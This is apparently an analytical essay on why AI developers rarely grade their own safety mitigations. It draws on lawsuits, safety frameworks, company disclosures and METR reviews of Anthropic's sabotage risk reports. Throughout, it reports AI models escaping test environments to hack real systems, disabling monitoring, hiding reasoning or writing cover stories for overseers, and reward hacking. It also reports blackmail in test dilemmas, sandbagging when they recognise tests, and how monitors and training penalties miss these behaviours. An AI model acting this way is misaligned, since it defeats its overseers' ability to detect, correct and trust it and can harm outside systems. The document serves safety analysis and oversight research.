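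A company also bears only part of the cost if its plan fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model would earn $400 million but carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the world would be better off without the release. But if the company could pay no more than $20 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected loss is only $200 million, and it still expects to gain $200 million from the release. An honest evaluation that stopped the release would cost the company that gain.

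Anthropic warned in the filing for its stock market listing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit that four advocacy groups brought against five AI companies.

This reasoning better explains why a company would not publish a poor grade than why it would not grade its plan at all. Managers still want to know whether a release could ruin them. They can commission a private estimate, and may show outside reviewers a fuller report than they publish.

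### Written estimates in court

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an attack on Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, attacked the platform for roughly two and a half days in July. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills at the time, and Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for answers to the test.

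California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", citing OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks over nearly a decade. It also quotes current and former employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

Some of Bonta's evidence against OpenAI comes from the company's research on its own mitigations. He cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a research report from a month later that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Critics want companies to publish this sort of finding, but California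 is now using OpenAI's published findings in its lawsuit against the company.

But Bonta is also suing over what OpenAI did not disclose. OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but it had made only 27 public. Bonta alleges that the company's assurances about monitoring and secure test environments misled people, and that it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. He wants a court to order changes, impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he describes.

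OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit seems to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general.

Florida has sued OpenAI too, over harm to ChatGPT's users. The state's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. A company therefore also runs a legal risk if it keeps quiet about safety problems.

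*Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on responsibility for AI systems, treats it as well established that courts can admit a company's internal safety reports as evidence of what it knew or could have foreseen. The paper argues that developers have a duty to act on such reports once they are available, just as tugboat operators had a duty to listen for weather warnings once radio became widespread.

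Some lawyers therefore advise companies to be careful about what they write down. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes a warning from the legal website FindLaw that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible design flaw may later implicate the company. The paper also cites *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 appeal over the fuel system of the Ford Pinto, as a precedent for companies losing after discussing risks in writing. It concludes that companies will tend to suppress such records unless the law requires them.

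In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan expects liability to discourage developers from investigating new risks as well as from disclosing them. Ramakrishnan finds the effect on investigation especially disturbing because society relies on developers to discover those risks, and wants government bodies or neutral experts to make sure developers investigate, but still considers negligence law the best part of tort law for governing AI. A Lawfare article gives more weight to the opposite effect, that fear of judgments and costly settlements can push companies to adopt safer practices.

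Fear of lawsuits could lead a company either to fix its safety plan or to avoid grading it, because a document's effect in court depends on what the company did after writing it. *Operational Agency* counts robust safeguards and human oversight as evidence about whether a developer took reasonable care, so a report that found a weakness and led to a repair might help the defence. A report would be most damaging if it gave the plan a poor grade just before the company released the model anyway.

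But liability does not easily explain why companies say more about threats than about mitigations. A threat estimate already shows that its author foresaw the danger, so a cautious lawyer would want to cut it too. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint quotes a Google DeepMind paper and the leaders of four of the companies on the dangers of AI, including Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". The plaintiffs write that the companies are "not wrong" about the danger. Although the companies have not graded their own plans, the plaintiffs allege that they have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm.

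### When a rival's safeguards are weaker

AI companies often assess a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to a baseline, such as a world without the model. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six companies' frameworks allow the baseline to include other developers' models. A company could use such a clause to justify weakening its own mitigations when a rival's are weaker.

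| Company | What its framework said in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to act. |
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without similar ones. It would have to say so publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and find no meaningful increase in overall risk. |
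| Google DeepMind | It might adjust security if a model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. |
| Meta | A model reaches the critical threshold only if the catastrophe would not happen without that particular model. |
| Microsoft | It considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models. |
| Amazon | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models. |

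Anthropic and OpenAI defend their clauses by arguing that strict safeguards on their own model do little to reduce the total risk if an equally capable model is available without them. Williams and colleagues at the research centre GovAI find this intuitively reasonable but think its conditions often aren't met. A terrorist would have to know about the unprotected model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both together. The argument is weaker still for accidents, such as a chatbot giving harmful health advice, because the harm grows with the number of people who use a badly protected model.

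In the brief's example, one model has a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event, and a second could double the risk. If the risks are independent, six such models together have about a 5.9% chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of causing one. Each company could still truthfully report that it had added only about one percentage point.

Under a clause like this, a company can show that its safeguards are no worse than someone else's instead of showing that they are good enough. Williams and colleagues doubt that a regulator would let an aviation company lower its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

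Yet using OpenAI's clause properly would require more evaluation. The company would have to assess both its own safeguards and its rival's, then share information to support the comparison. The brief questions whether companies can do this, because they appear to lack rigorous ways to measure how well even their own mitigations work.

The clauses are evidence of what companies want to be free to do, not of what competition has made them do. Williams and colleagues also point out that high standards can benefit a company. A reputation for safety may attract customers and staff, give the company more influence over future regulation, and limit the damage to its name after an accident.

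Companies have also retreated from promises to pause, as Google DeepMind did in its April 2026 framework. Anthropic now distinguishes slowing down alone from slowing down together with its competitors. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes Anthropic's own pauses and says the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace of the whole industry.

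If competition is the obstacle, a coordinated slowdown should make it easier for a company to publish an honest grade, because admitting a weakness would not put it behind a competitor that hadn't. Weaker pledges should also make this easier, though for a less welcome reason, because a poor grade would no longer oblige the company to stop. So far this has not happened at Google DeepMind, which still promises only in limited terms to share its assessments.

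### Work that falls between teams

A plan can also go ungraded when nobody fears the grade. One team might accurately report what a model can do, and another how often the filters work, while the executives who approve the release assume that somebody has used both reports to assess the plan. An internal audit could catch the omission, but seven of the twelve safety frameworks that SaferAI scored got zero for internal audit.

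There is little direct evidence that this happens inside companies. The closest is Anthropic's August post about the three incidents in which its models hacked real systems during tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but the outside organisation that ran the test environment had mistakenly left it connected. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of that environment.

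Anthropic spent much of the spring strengthening its security, but concedes that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those that outsiders ran. It monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally checked only a sample of the records afterwards. Automated monitors also flagged some of the company's training tasks as flawed, but human reviewers mistook the warnings for false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

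In both cases, a safeguard failed where one party depended on another, and there is no sign that anyone benefited. The cases don't show that Anthropic's testers, engineers and executives each left the whole plan to the others. A company could reduce doubt about whether anyone is looking after the whole plan by making one person responsible for it, as safety engineers name a risk owner for each remaining danger.

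### What individuals say that companies don't

Some people inside the companies are much franker than official documents. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund. Anthropic's Risk Reports, by contrast, rate most dangers from its own models "low" or "very low".

The two judgements can both be right, because Amodei was talking about everyone's AI over a longer period. But his figure is also a rough estimate of residual risk. Unless he expected companies and governments to do nothing, the figure implies a substantial chance that their combined plans will fail.

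Some doubts expressed by staff bear more directly on whether their employers' safeguards work. More than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that many employees no longer believe the companies' most powerful internal models can be safely released, because the models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

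According to these sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Companies have relied on reading a model's step-by-step reasoning for signs of trouble, and this behavior would undermine that mitigation. Several employees felt that executives no longer grasped how severe the risks are, and those who understood what releasing the models would mean feared that executives would put profit before safety.

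OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the hardest safety work was still ahead. It said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security.

These accounts come from more than two dozen people, a small part of the staff of two large companies, and worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter. The accounts still make it harder to believe that companies publish no verdict on their plans because nobody inside has formed one. An employee's opinion doesn't trigger a rule in the safety framework, and giving it anonymously carries little personal risk. If incentives keep companies from publishing a verdict, we would expect employees to be more willing to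 give one anonymously.

Another, more innocent explanation is that a company has to agree on what to publish, while one person can offer a guess. Anthropic's senior staff were divided over whether to call the risk of misalignment "low" or "very low". Also, not everyone who speaks frankly is anonymous or opposed to management. In September Anthropic's alignment lead, Evan Hubinger, posted that development "is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", quoting an essay by Amodei. Altman has publicly praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development.

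### Who in government would want a poor grade

Few people inside a government would gain from a finding that its AI policy will probably fail. The minister who announced the policy would have to defend or replace it, and the officials who run it might lose their budget. Those who would benefit are opposition politicians, auditors and perhaps a rival department that wanted the work. In the United States, the public scrutiny of the sector assessments and of Executive Order 14409 came from bodies that work for Congress, which fits this pattern.

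An agency that reports a growing threat and a need for more staff may get the staff. It gets no such reward for reporting that its programme can't work however many people it hires. Agencies are therefore likely to report alarming threats and modest shortfalls, but rarely outright failure.

This is an inference from how budgets and elections work. The template the agencies followed is a simpler explanation for the gaps in the American sector assessments.

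If incentives are the explanation, we should expect state governments to show much less interest in judging their own safeguards than they have shown in judging OpenAI's. Attorneys general can win public credit and penalties by exposing a company's failures. California's SB 53 had been in force for about six months when the agents attacked Hugging Face. A study of why the law didn't prevent the attack would evaluate California's own mitigation, and it is harder to name a state official who would gain by commissioning it.

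### Companies that publish bad news

Companies do sometimes publish information that might hurt them, as Anthropic did in its August post. Besides the dismissed warnings, the post reveals that a fraction of training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for their written reasoning. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this because it could teach models to hide what they are really thinking. In April the company stopped all changes to its main collection of training tasks for about a month. During that time it flagged more than 10% of the collection for problems such as broken tasks or reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the work.

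The company then tested what those flaws could do by deliberately training a model on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating and putting it through simulated cyber incidents and other tests. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack other systems, and to satisfy a grader, it would give advice on building biological weapons. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to that degree in the same cyber simulations. The result supports the company's quality checks, but it also shows how much depends on those checks, which had been failing.

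Concern for its reputation probably explains part of Anthropic's candour. The UK's AI Security Institute had reported an incident involving Claude on 4 August, and OpenAI's disclosures had already drawn attention to the problem, so silence would have looked bad. But that concern can't explain what the company did before the incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. From April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

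Regulation explains less. SB 53 holds companies to the frameworks they publish, which gives them a reason to check their compliance, but hardly a reason to volunteer that reviewers had approved bad training tasks. Internal conviction is a better explanation, though it is hard to separate from self-interest, since a model that cheats on its training tasks is also a worse product and stolen model weights would hurt the company that owned them. The contractor filter gap is better evidence of conviction, because disclosing it made Anthropic's earlier rating look wrong and had no obvious commercial benefit.

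The liability explanation in particular does not fit OpenAI's behaviour well. California announced its investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. OpenAI then reported in early October that its agents could disable monitoring, and published its findings on supervision a month later. It kept publishing evidence that investigators could use, though it may have expected them to discover the problems anyway.

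A narrower version of the incentive explanation fits these cases better. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* warns that companies that disclose voluntarily can mislead by choosing what to reveal. A company may lose fairly little by admitting a past failure once it can also describe the repair, as Anthropic did with its training tasks. It loses more by admitting that its present plan may fail and that nobody knows how to fix it, because readers will ask why the company is carrying on. Even this version has an exception. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment although it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower one.

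## Whether a mitigation is harder to measure than a threat

A company with nothing to hide might still publish no verdict on its safety plan, because it can't tell whether the plan will work. On this more innocent explanation, assessments say more about threats than about mitigations because threats are easier to measure. The argument depends on six claims:

1. One success proves that a model has a dangerous ability, but no number of failed attacks proves that a safeguard will hold.
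2. Attackers change their methods once they meet a safeguard.
3. Catastrophic failures are too rare for anyone to count.
4. A model may behave differently when somebody is testing it.
5. A safety plan has to cover future models, which nobody can test yet.
6. Publishing a weakness can help attackers.

If these claims are true, an author who lists mitigations without judging them may just be refusing to claim more than the evidence supports. Most of the claims are true, but several apply equally to threats. The danger of helping attackers is a reason to keep findings about a mitigation secret, but it doesn't justify failing to evaluate the mitigation.

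### What one success proves

Testers know that a model can break into a computer once it has done so in a test, but even after a hundred people have attacked a filter and failed, the next person may still get through.

Tests of ability have the same weakness when the model fails. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one, because a model that fails a task might succeed with better tools or instructions. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of the instances of a common type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them over several attempts.

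So it is easy to prove that a model can hack or that a filter can fail, and hard to prove that it can't. "This model is too weak to help anyone build a biological weapon" is a threat estimate, but it is about as hard to prove as "this filter will stop anyone who tries". Companies still make such claims about weak models, and Anthropic's case for its less capable models depends almost entirely on one.

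A mitigation is still harder to measure in practice, because readers want to know how often it fails, and finding that out takes many trials. One successful hack is enough for a useful warning, but one successful jailbreak shows only that a filter is imperfect, which most readers had already assumed.

### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose a red team attacks a safeguard n times and never gets through. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of succeeding, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly ask how large p could be before a clean result became less than 5% likely:

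(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When n is large, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Successful attacks this would allow per million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A company can run three million trials if a computer writes the prompts and grades the answers, but not if each trial takes hours. The UK's AI Security Institute ran GPT-6.2 Astra against its hardest simulated network twelve times. Even if the network had withstood every attack, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would have been about 22%.

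The trials also have to be independent. If a red team makes 30,000 attempts by rewording 30 basic tricks, the result may be little more informative than 30 independent trials, which would put the bound near 10% instead of 0.01%.

Attackers who adapt are a worse problem, because the bound assumes that they choose their attempts the same way testers do. Suppose a filter stops everything except requests with one odd phrasing, which appears in one in a million test prompts. A test with 30,000 random prompts has a 97% chance of missing it. But once an attacker finds the phrasing and posts it online, everyone who copies it gets through, even if the test correctly measured the failure rate for random prompts.

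A single failure rate is unreliable when attackers adapt, but the safeguard can still be evaluated. It makes more sense to measure how much time or money it takes to break the safeguard, as Clymer and colleagues do in their example safety case. The company has to repeat the test because the result goes out of date as attackers improve.

The rarity of catastrophes makes threats as hard to measure as mitigations. Nobody can count how often AI has caused a disaster that killed thousands of people, so there is no such count from which to estimate either the likelihood of a disaster or the share of disasters that safeguards would prevent. But testers can count lesser failures that would have to come first, such as a dangerous answer that gets past a filter.

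### A penalty that hid the cheating

Training can also make a mitigation look better than it is, because it changes a model's behaviour in whatever way earns a higher score. Google found an example when a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites this episode as an example of why the company doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

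*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that analyses a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the model's solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who saw only the drop in word frequency would have thought the penalty was working.

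If those features track the number of hacks, the figures imply roughly the following change for every 100 hacks at the start of training:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, the hacks the model mentioned fell by only about 10%, while the unmentioned ones quadrupled. The model presumably also wrote less about the hacks it mentioned, which would explain why the vocabulary shrank so much more.

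Google compared this with a similar run after removing the model's reasoning from view. In that run the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which is evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the first run. The comparison is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra hacking, which might have increased anyway as the model learned which tricks earned reward. The result also comes from one small run, and the features of a solution are only an indirect sign of cheating.

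There is a theoretical reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere. According to *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026), training can favour the violations that an imperfect monitor misses when breaking a rule earns a model more than it loses to the monitor's penalties.

Mitigations are harder to measure than threats in this respect, because a filter or a penalty can change the evidence that people use to judge it. Here, the penalty made the model write less about cheating. Google noticed because it also examined the solutions, but a company that read only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty worked.

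### Training on the test

Anthropic ran into a related problem when it tried to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI learns that the manager who is about to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22% of cases, averaged over the three tests.

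Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, first used Claude to generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios. They trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which the AI resisted the temptation. The table gives the results of this and later attempts. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads.

| What the examples contained | Amount of text | Harmful choices on the test |
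|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| An AI that resists temptation in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples of that kind | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI that advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The models in the last two rows did similarly well on the test but differed on a separate automated audit, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on the audit. The model that had learned from giving advice did best on the audit, although its training was much less like the test.

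Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released as a product, had the same weakness. Anthropic trained it on scenarios like the test and got its blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A system card that reported only the blackmail rate would have made the two models look about equally safe. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

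They are also cautious about their own results. Most of the experiments used small and medium-sized models, and they don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating. The audit covers a finite list of failures, so a model that scores well could still fail in other ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the original blackmail research, describes four more kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

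An assessor can't work out how a model will behave from a description of its safety training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical training in good behaviour at the last stage. The models could still end up with different values, depending on the text they had been trained on earlier about how they were supposed to behave.

A single favourable test result is therefore weak evidence about a mitigation. But Google and Anthropic both discovered the problem by checking a second measure that the training had not targeted, and both published their findings. An independent check like this takes time and money, but these companies could do it with methods they already had.

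### Models that recognise a test, and models that don't exist yet

Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model might recognise a test for dangerous abilities and deliberately do badly. It might also behave well in a dilemma only because it recognises that the dilemma is a test. Such a test can reveal misbehaviour, but passing it doesn't show that the model would behave well elsewhere. Small details can also change the result. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less often when the AI in the story was named Claude than when it had another name.

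This problem affects estimates of threats as well. Evaluators can underestimate the threat if a model hides its hacking skills, and overestimate how well its safety training worked if it hides bad behaviour. Both errors make the model seem safer than it is, so they are a reason for caution about the whole assessment, but not a special reason to leave out the mitigations.

Companies have made judgements despite the problem. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) considered whether deception could be seriously distorting its evidence about its model's capabilities and goals. It conceded that it was not highly confident its tests had brought out the model's full capacity for sabotage, and went on to assess specific ways the model could cause a catastrophe. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon also has a section on whether the model recognises tests of its knowledge of chemical, biological and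 nuclear weapons and deliberately does badly on them.

Developers often look in the current model for warning signs of what future models will be able to do, assuming that a weaker form of a dangerous ability will appear early enough for them to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart argue that developers can't count on this, because the dangerous ability may follow its warning sign sooner than expected or appear at the same time. A company can still prevent misuse by testing the finished model thoroughly and deciding not to release it, but that may be too late for misalignment, because a powerful model could do serious harm during training or while only the company's staff are using it.

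A filter's success today may be weak evidence of how well it will work on the next model. But forecasts of threats are uncertain in the same way, and governments publish those anyway. US intelligence agencies projected the number of missiles threatening the country in 2035, but not how many its defences would stop.

Authors can also limit a verdict to current models, so that readers know roughly when it will stop applying. Anthropic did this in April when it judged the errors in its safety processes.

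### Putting numbers on plans

Some researchers do judge whole safety plans, and anyone who thinks this is impossible has to explain why. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI safely even if it is misaligned. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) compares five plans for preventing AI from taking over, each of which assumes less political will than the one before.

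| Plan | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation gives the world about 10 years for safety work and a slow, controlled transition to powerful AI. |
| B | The US government secures a lead of 1 to 3 years for safety work. |
| C | A leading company has a lead of 2 to 9 months and spends it on safety. |
| D | A small team inside a company works on safety with limited computing power and little support. |
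| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, so the priority is to build political will. |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are personal judgements of how likely a takeover would be if each plan's assumptions held. There are no past cases to base them on.

The exact figures deserve little weight, but the gap between them is informative because it is so large that sizeable errors would not close it. The odds of a takeover are about 1 to 13 under Plan A and 3 to 1 under Plan E. If Greenblatt is too optimistic about Plan A by a factor of two in the odds, and too pessimistic about Plan E by the same factor, the risks would be about 13% and 60%, and Plan A would still be much safer. For a reader who thinks the errors could be ten times larger, the only reason to trust even the ranking is the common-sense point that more time and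 effort should help.

The estimates also rest on assumptions that others can dispute. In the critique *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects the company to have a lead of less than a month to spend on alignment research. If so, Anthropic would not have the time that Plan C requires, and its chances would presumably be worse than Greenblatt's estimate for that plan.

Greenblatt also used the estimates to decide that efforts should mainly go into Plans C and D. But the figures don't isolate the effect of any particular safeguard, since the plans differ in how much time and support they have. The exercise shows that someone can put a number on a plan, but Greenblatt doesn't run any of the AI companies, so it doesn't show that a company would do this for its own plan.

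Structured expert elicitation is harder to dismiss than a single researcher's guess, because many experts answer the same precisely worded questions and readers can see how far they disagree. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, used this method to estimate biological risks. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. With safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the 1.5% estimate fell to 0.4%.

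The experts expected the two measures to remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. They could easily be wrong, because hardly anyone has experience of such epidemics. They also judged the measures as the question described them, whereas a real filter may not run everywhere its owner thinks it does. Still, their answers about the mitigations are no more speculative than their answers about the threat.

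### What difficulty leaves unexplained

Mitigations are hard to measure, which is a good explanation for why companies don't prove that their safeguards will hold or publish a failure rate that covers every future attacker. It also helps to explain why their judgements of alignment are mostly in words. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) describes the current discussion as mainly qualitative and proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a bad trait more common. It appeared too late for any of the company assessments discussed so far to use it.

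Much of what is missing from published assessments doesn't require difficult measurement. Ten of the 17 American sector assessments did not match any of their mitigations to risks, a task that takes thought but no experiment. Some companies don't say how much risk they would accept, which they could decide without measuring anything. Staff can find out whether a filter is running on every platform by checking settings and logs, and Anthropic's eleven-month gap was a failure to check. A company that controls both versions of its model can also run the same questions with safeguards on and off fairly easily.

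An author who can't judge a plan can still say so and explain why. Google DeepMind did this for its AGI roadmap, and Anthropic did it in April for its checks on training tasks. If authors skipped evaluating mitigations mainly because it is difficult, such admissions should be common.

The worry about helping attackers explains even less. That worry is a good reason not to publish a working jailbreak, but a company can fix the fault first and describe it afterwards, as Anthropic did with its contractor platforms. If there is no fix, the company can give an overall rating without the details. The worry hardly applies to plans for alignment, because a criminal learns nothing useful from a company's admission that it doesn't know how to align a much more capable model.

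The difficulty of measuring mitigations also can't easily explain why companies differ, since they all face the same statistical problems and adaptive attackers. Anthropic regularly rates its residual risk, while DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had not published a strategy by June 2026. Some of that gap may be due to the expense of red teams, and a company with weaker models may have less to evaluate. But it costs very little to write down a strategy and say which parts are untested.

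## What outside reviewers found when they checked a developer's safety argument

The nonprofit METR reviewed five of Anthropic's safety arguments between October 2025 and November 2026. In at least four of the five, it agreed that the risk was low or very low, though it often found the reasoning weak. Most of its objections concerned the models' capabilities (what they can do) and propensities (what they tend to do). When METR discussed Anthropic's mitigations, it mainly checked whether the company's reasoning about them made sense, and seldom checked whether the mitigations worked.

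### The pilot report on sabotage

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was practice for reports that the company's safety policy might later require. It concluded that there was a very low but not quite negligible risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) summarises Anthropic's safety argument as three claims about Claude Opus 4, one of the two models covered. The model was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. The first two claims are about capability and the third is about propensity. All three could also be true of a model with no safeguards around it.

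The reviewers read an unredacted version of the report and an internal critique of it, and interviewed one employee. They agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. Their final review lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, down from six significant and 17 minor in an earlier draft. They called an issue "significant" if it added real uncertainty about a claim without changing the overall verdict.

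The most useful result came from a checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing down misaligned thoughts. Such a penalty can teach a model to stop mentioning its cheating, as Google's accidental experiment later showed. Anthropic first answered that this pressure had been negligible. When the reviewers asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic found this probable error because an outsider asked a precise question, and nobody had to run a new test on the model.

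METR reviewed Anthropic's argument for one mitigation, the monitoring of its models, but did not test the monitoring itself. It asked how the company checked the monitors' accuracy and received some evidence. It considered testing the monitors on its own collection of examples of AI misbehaviour, but dropped the idea because the examples did not match what the monitors were meant to detect. METR thought Anthropic might be overconfident about the monitoring's reliability, and recommended testing it on real incidents or on models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned.

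One of the significant issues shows why it is hard to assess capabilities separately from mitigations. Anthropic argued that sabotaging safety research or poisoning the training data of later models would be too complex for a model. METR objected that Anthropic had not explained how it assessed this complexity, which probably depends on the precautions in place. METR wrote that with no precautions at all, the models of the time might have been capable of sabotage. Anthropic's claim about a model's limited abilities was therefore partly a claim about the company's security, which the report had not spelled out.

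### Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic sent METR a similar report on a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, again rating the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". METR again agreed with the rating in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, but found significant problems in the reasoning behind three of Anthropic's four main claims.

| Anthropic's claim | Quality of the reasoning | Did METR agree? |
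|---|---|---|
| Current training methods are fairly unlikely to give a model dangerous goals | Significant issues | Mostly |
| Tests and monitoring found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The model's limits make ambitious harm very difficult while security and monitoring are in place | Significant issues | Yes |

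The reviewers were unsure about the third claim because Opus 4.6 might have recognised that it was being tested. They also knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught, and an assessment that misses small faults might also miss a serious one. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, they had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5, though they cautioned that they had not checked the two models in the same way.

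The reviewers' other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do on its own. The company relied mainly on a small staff survey, which METR did not trust to detect new dangerous abilities.

Anthropic and METR settled several smaller points in private correspondence. Anthropic also told METR that one of the company's experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 had probably performed worse than the company had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's skill at sabotage, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained unnoticed errors.

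METR added that it would have been less confident in its verdict if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence is only as reliable as the search for incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems during a test in January. Anthropic's first search for such cases, in July, missed a set of transcripts that staff came across in August while gathering material to share with METR.

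The January incident does not refute METR's verdict, because it happened in a test and not in public use. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as the four it already knew about. But the fourth incident supports METR's 2025 recommendation that the company put more effort into recording incidents and showing them to reviewers, so that a report of finding none would carry more weight.

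This review judged mitigations more than the first one did, because Anthropic's fourth claim mentions its safeguards and METR devoted a short section to them. In that section, METR made four minor objections, all about the quality of the argument. For example, Anthropic had compared the model's access to that of a single employee, and METR replied that an AI used across a company probably has many more places to look for security holes than one person does. Anthropic revised its report in March, and METR withdrew three of the four objections. The revision improved the argument, but revising a report doesn't by itself improve the monitoring.

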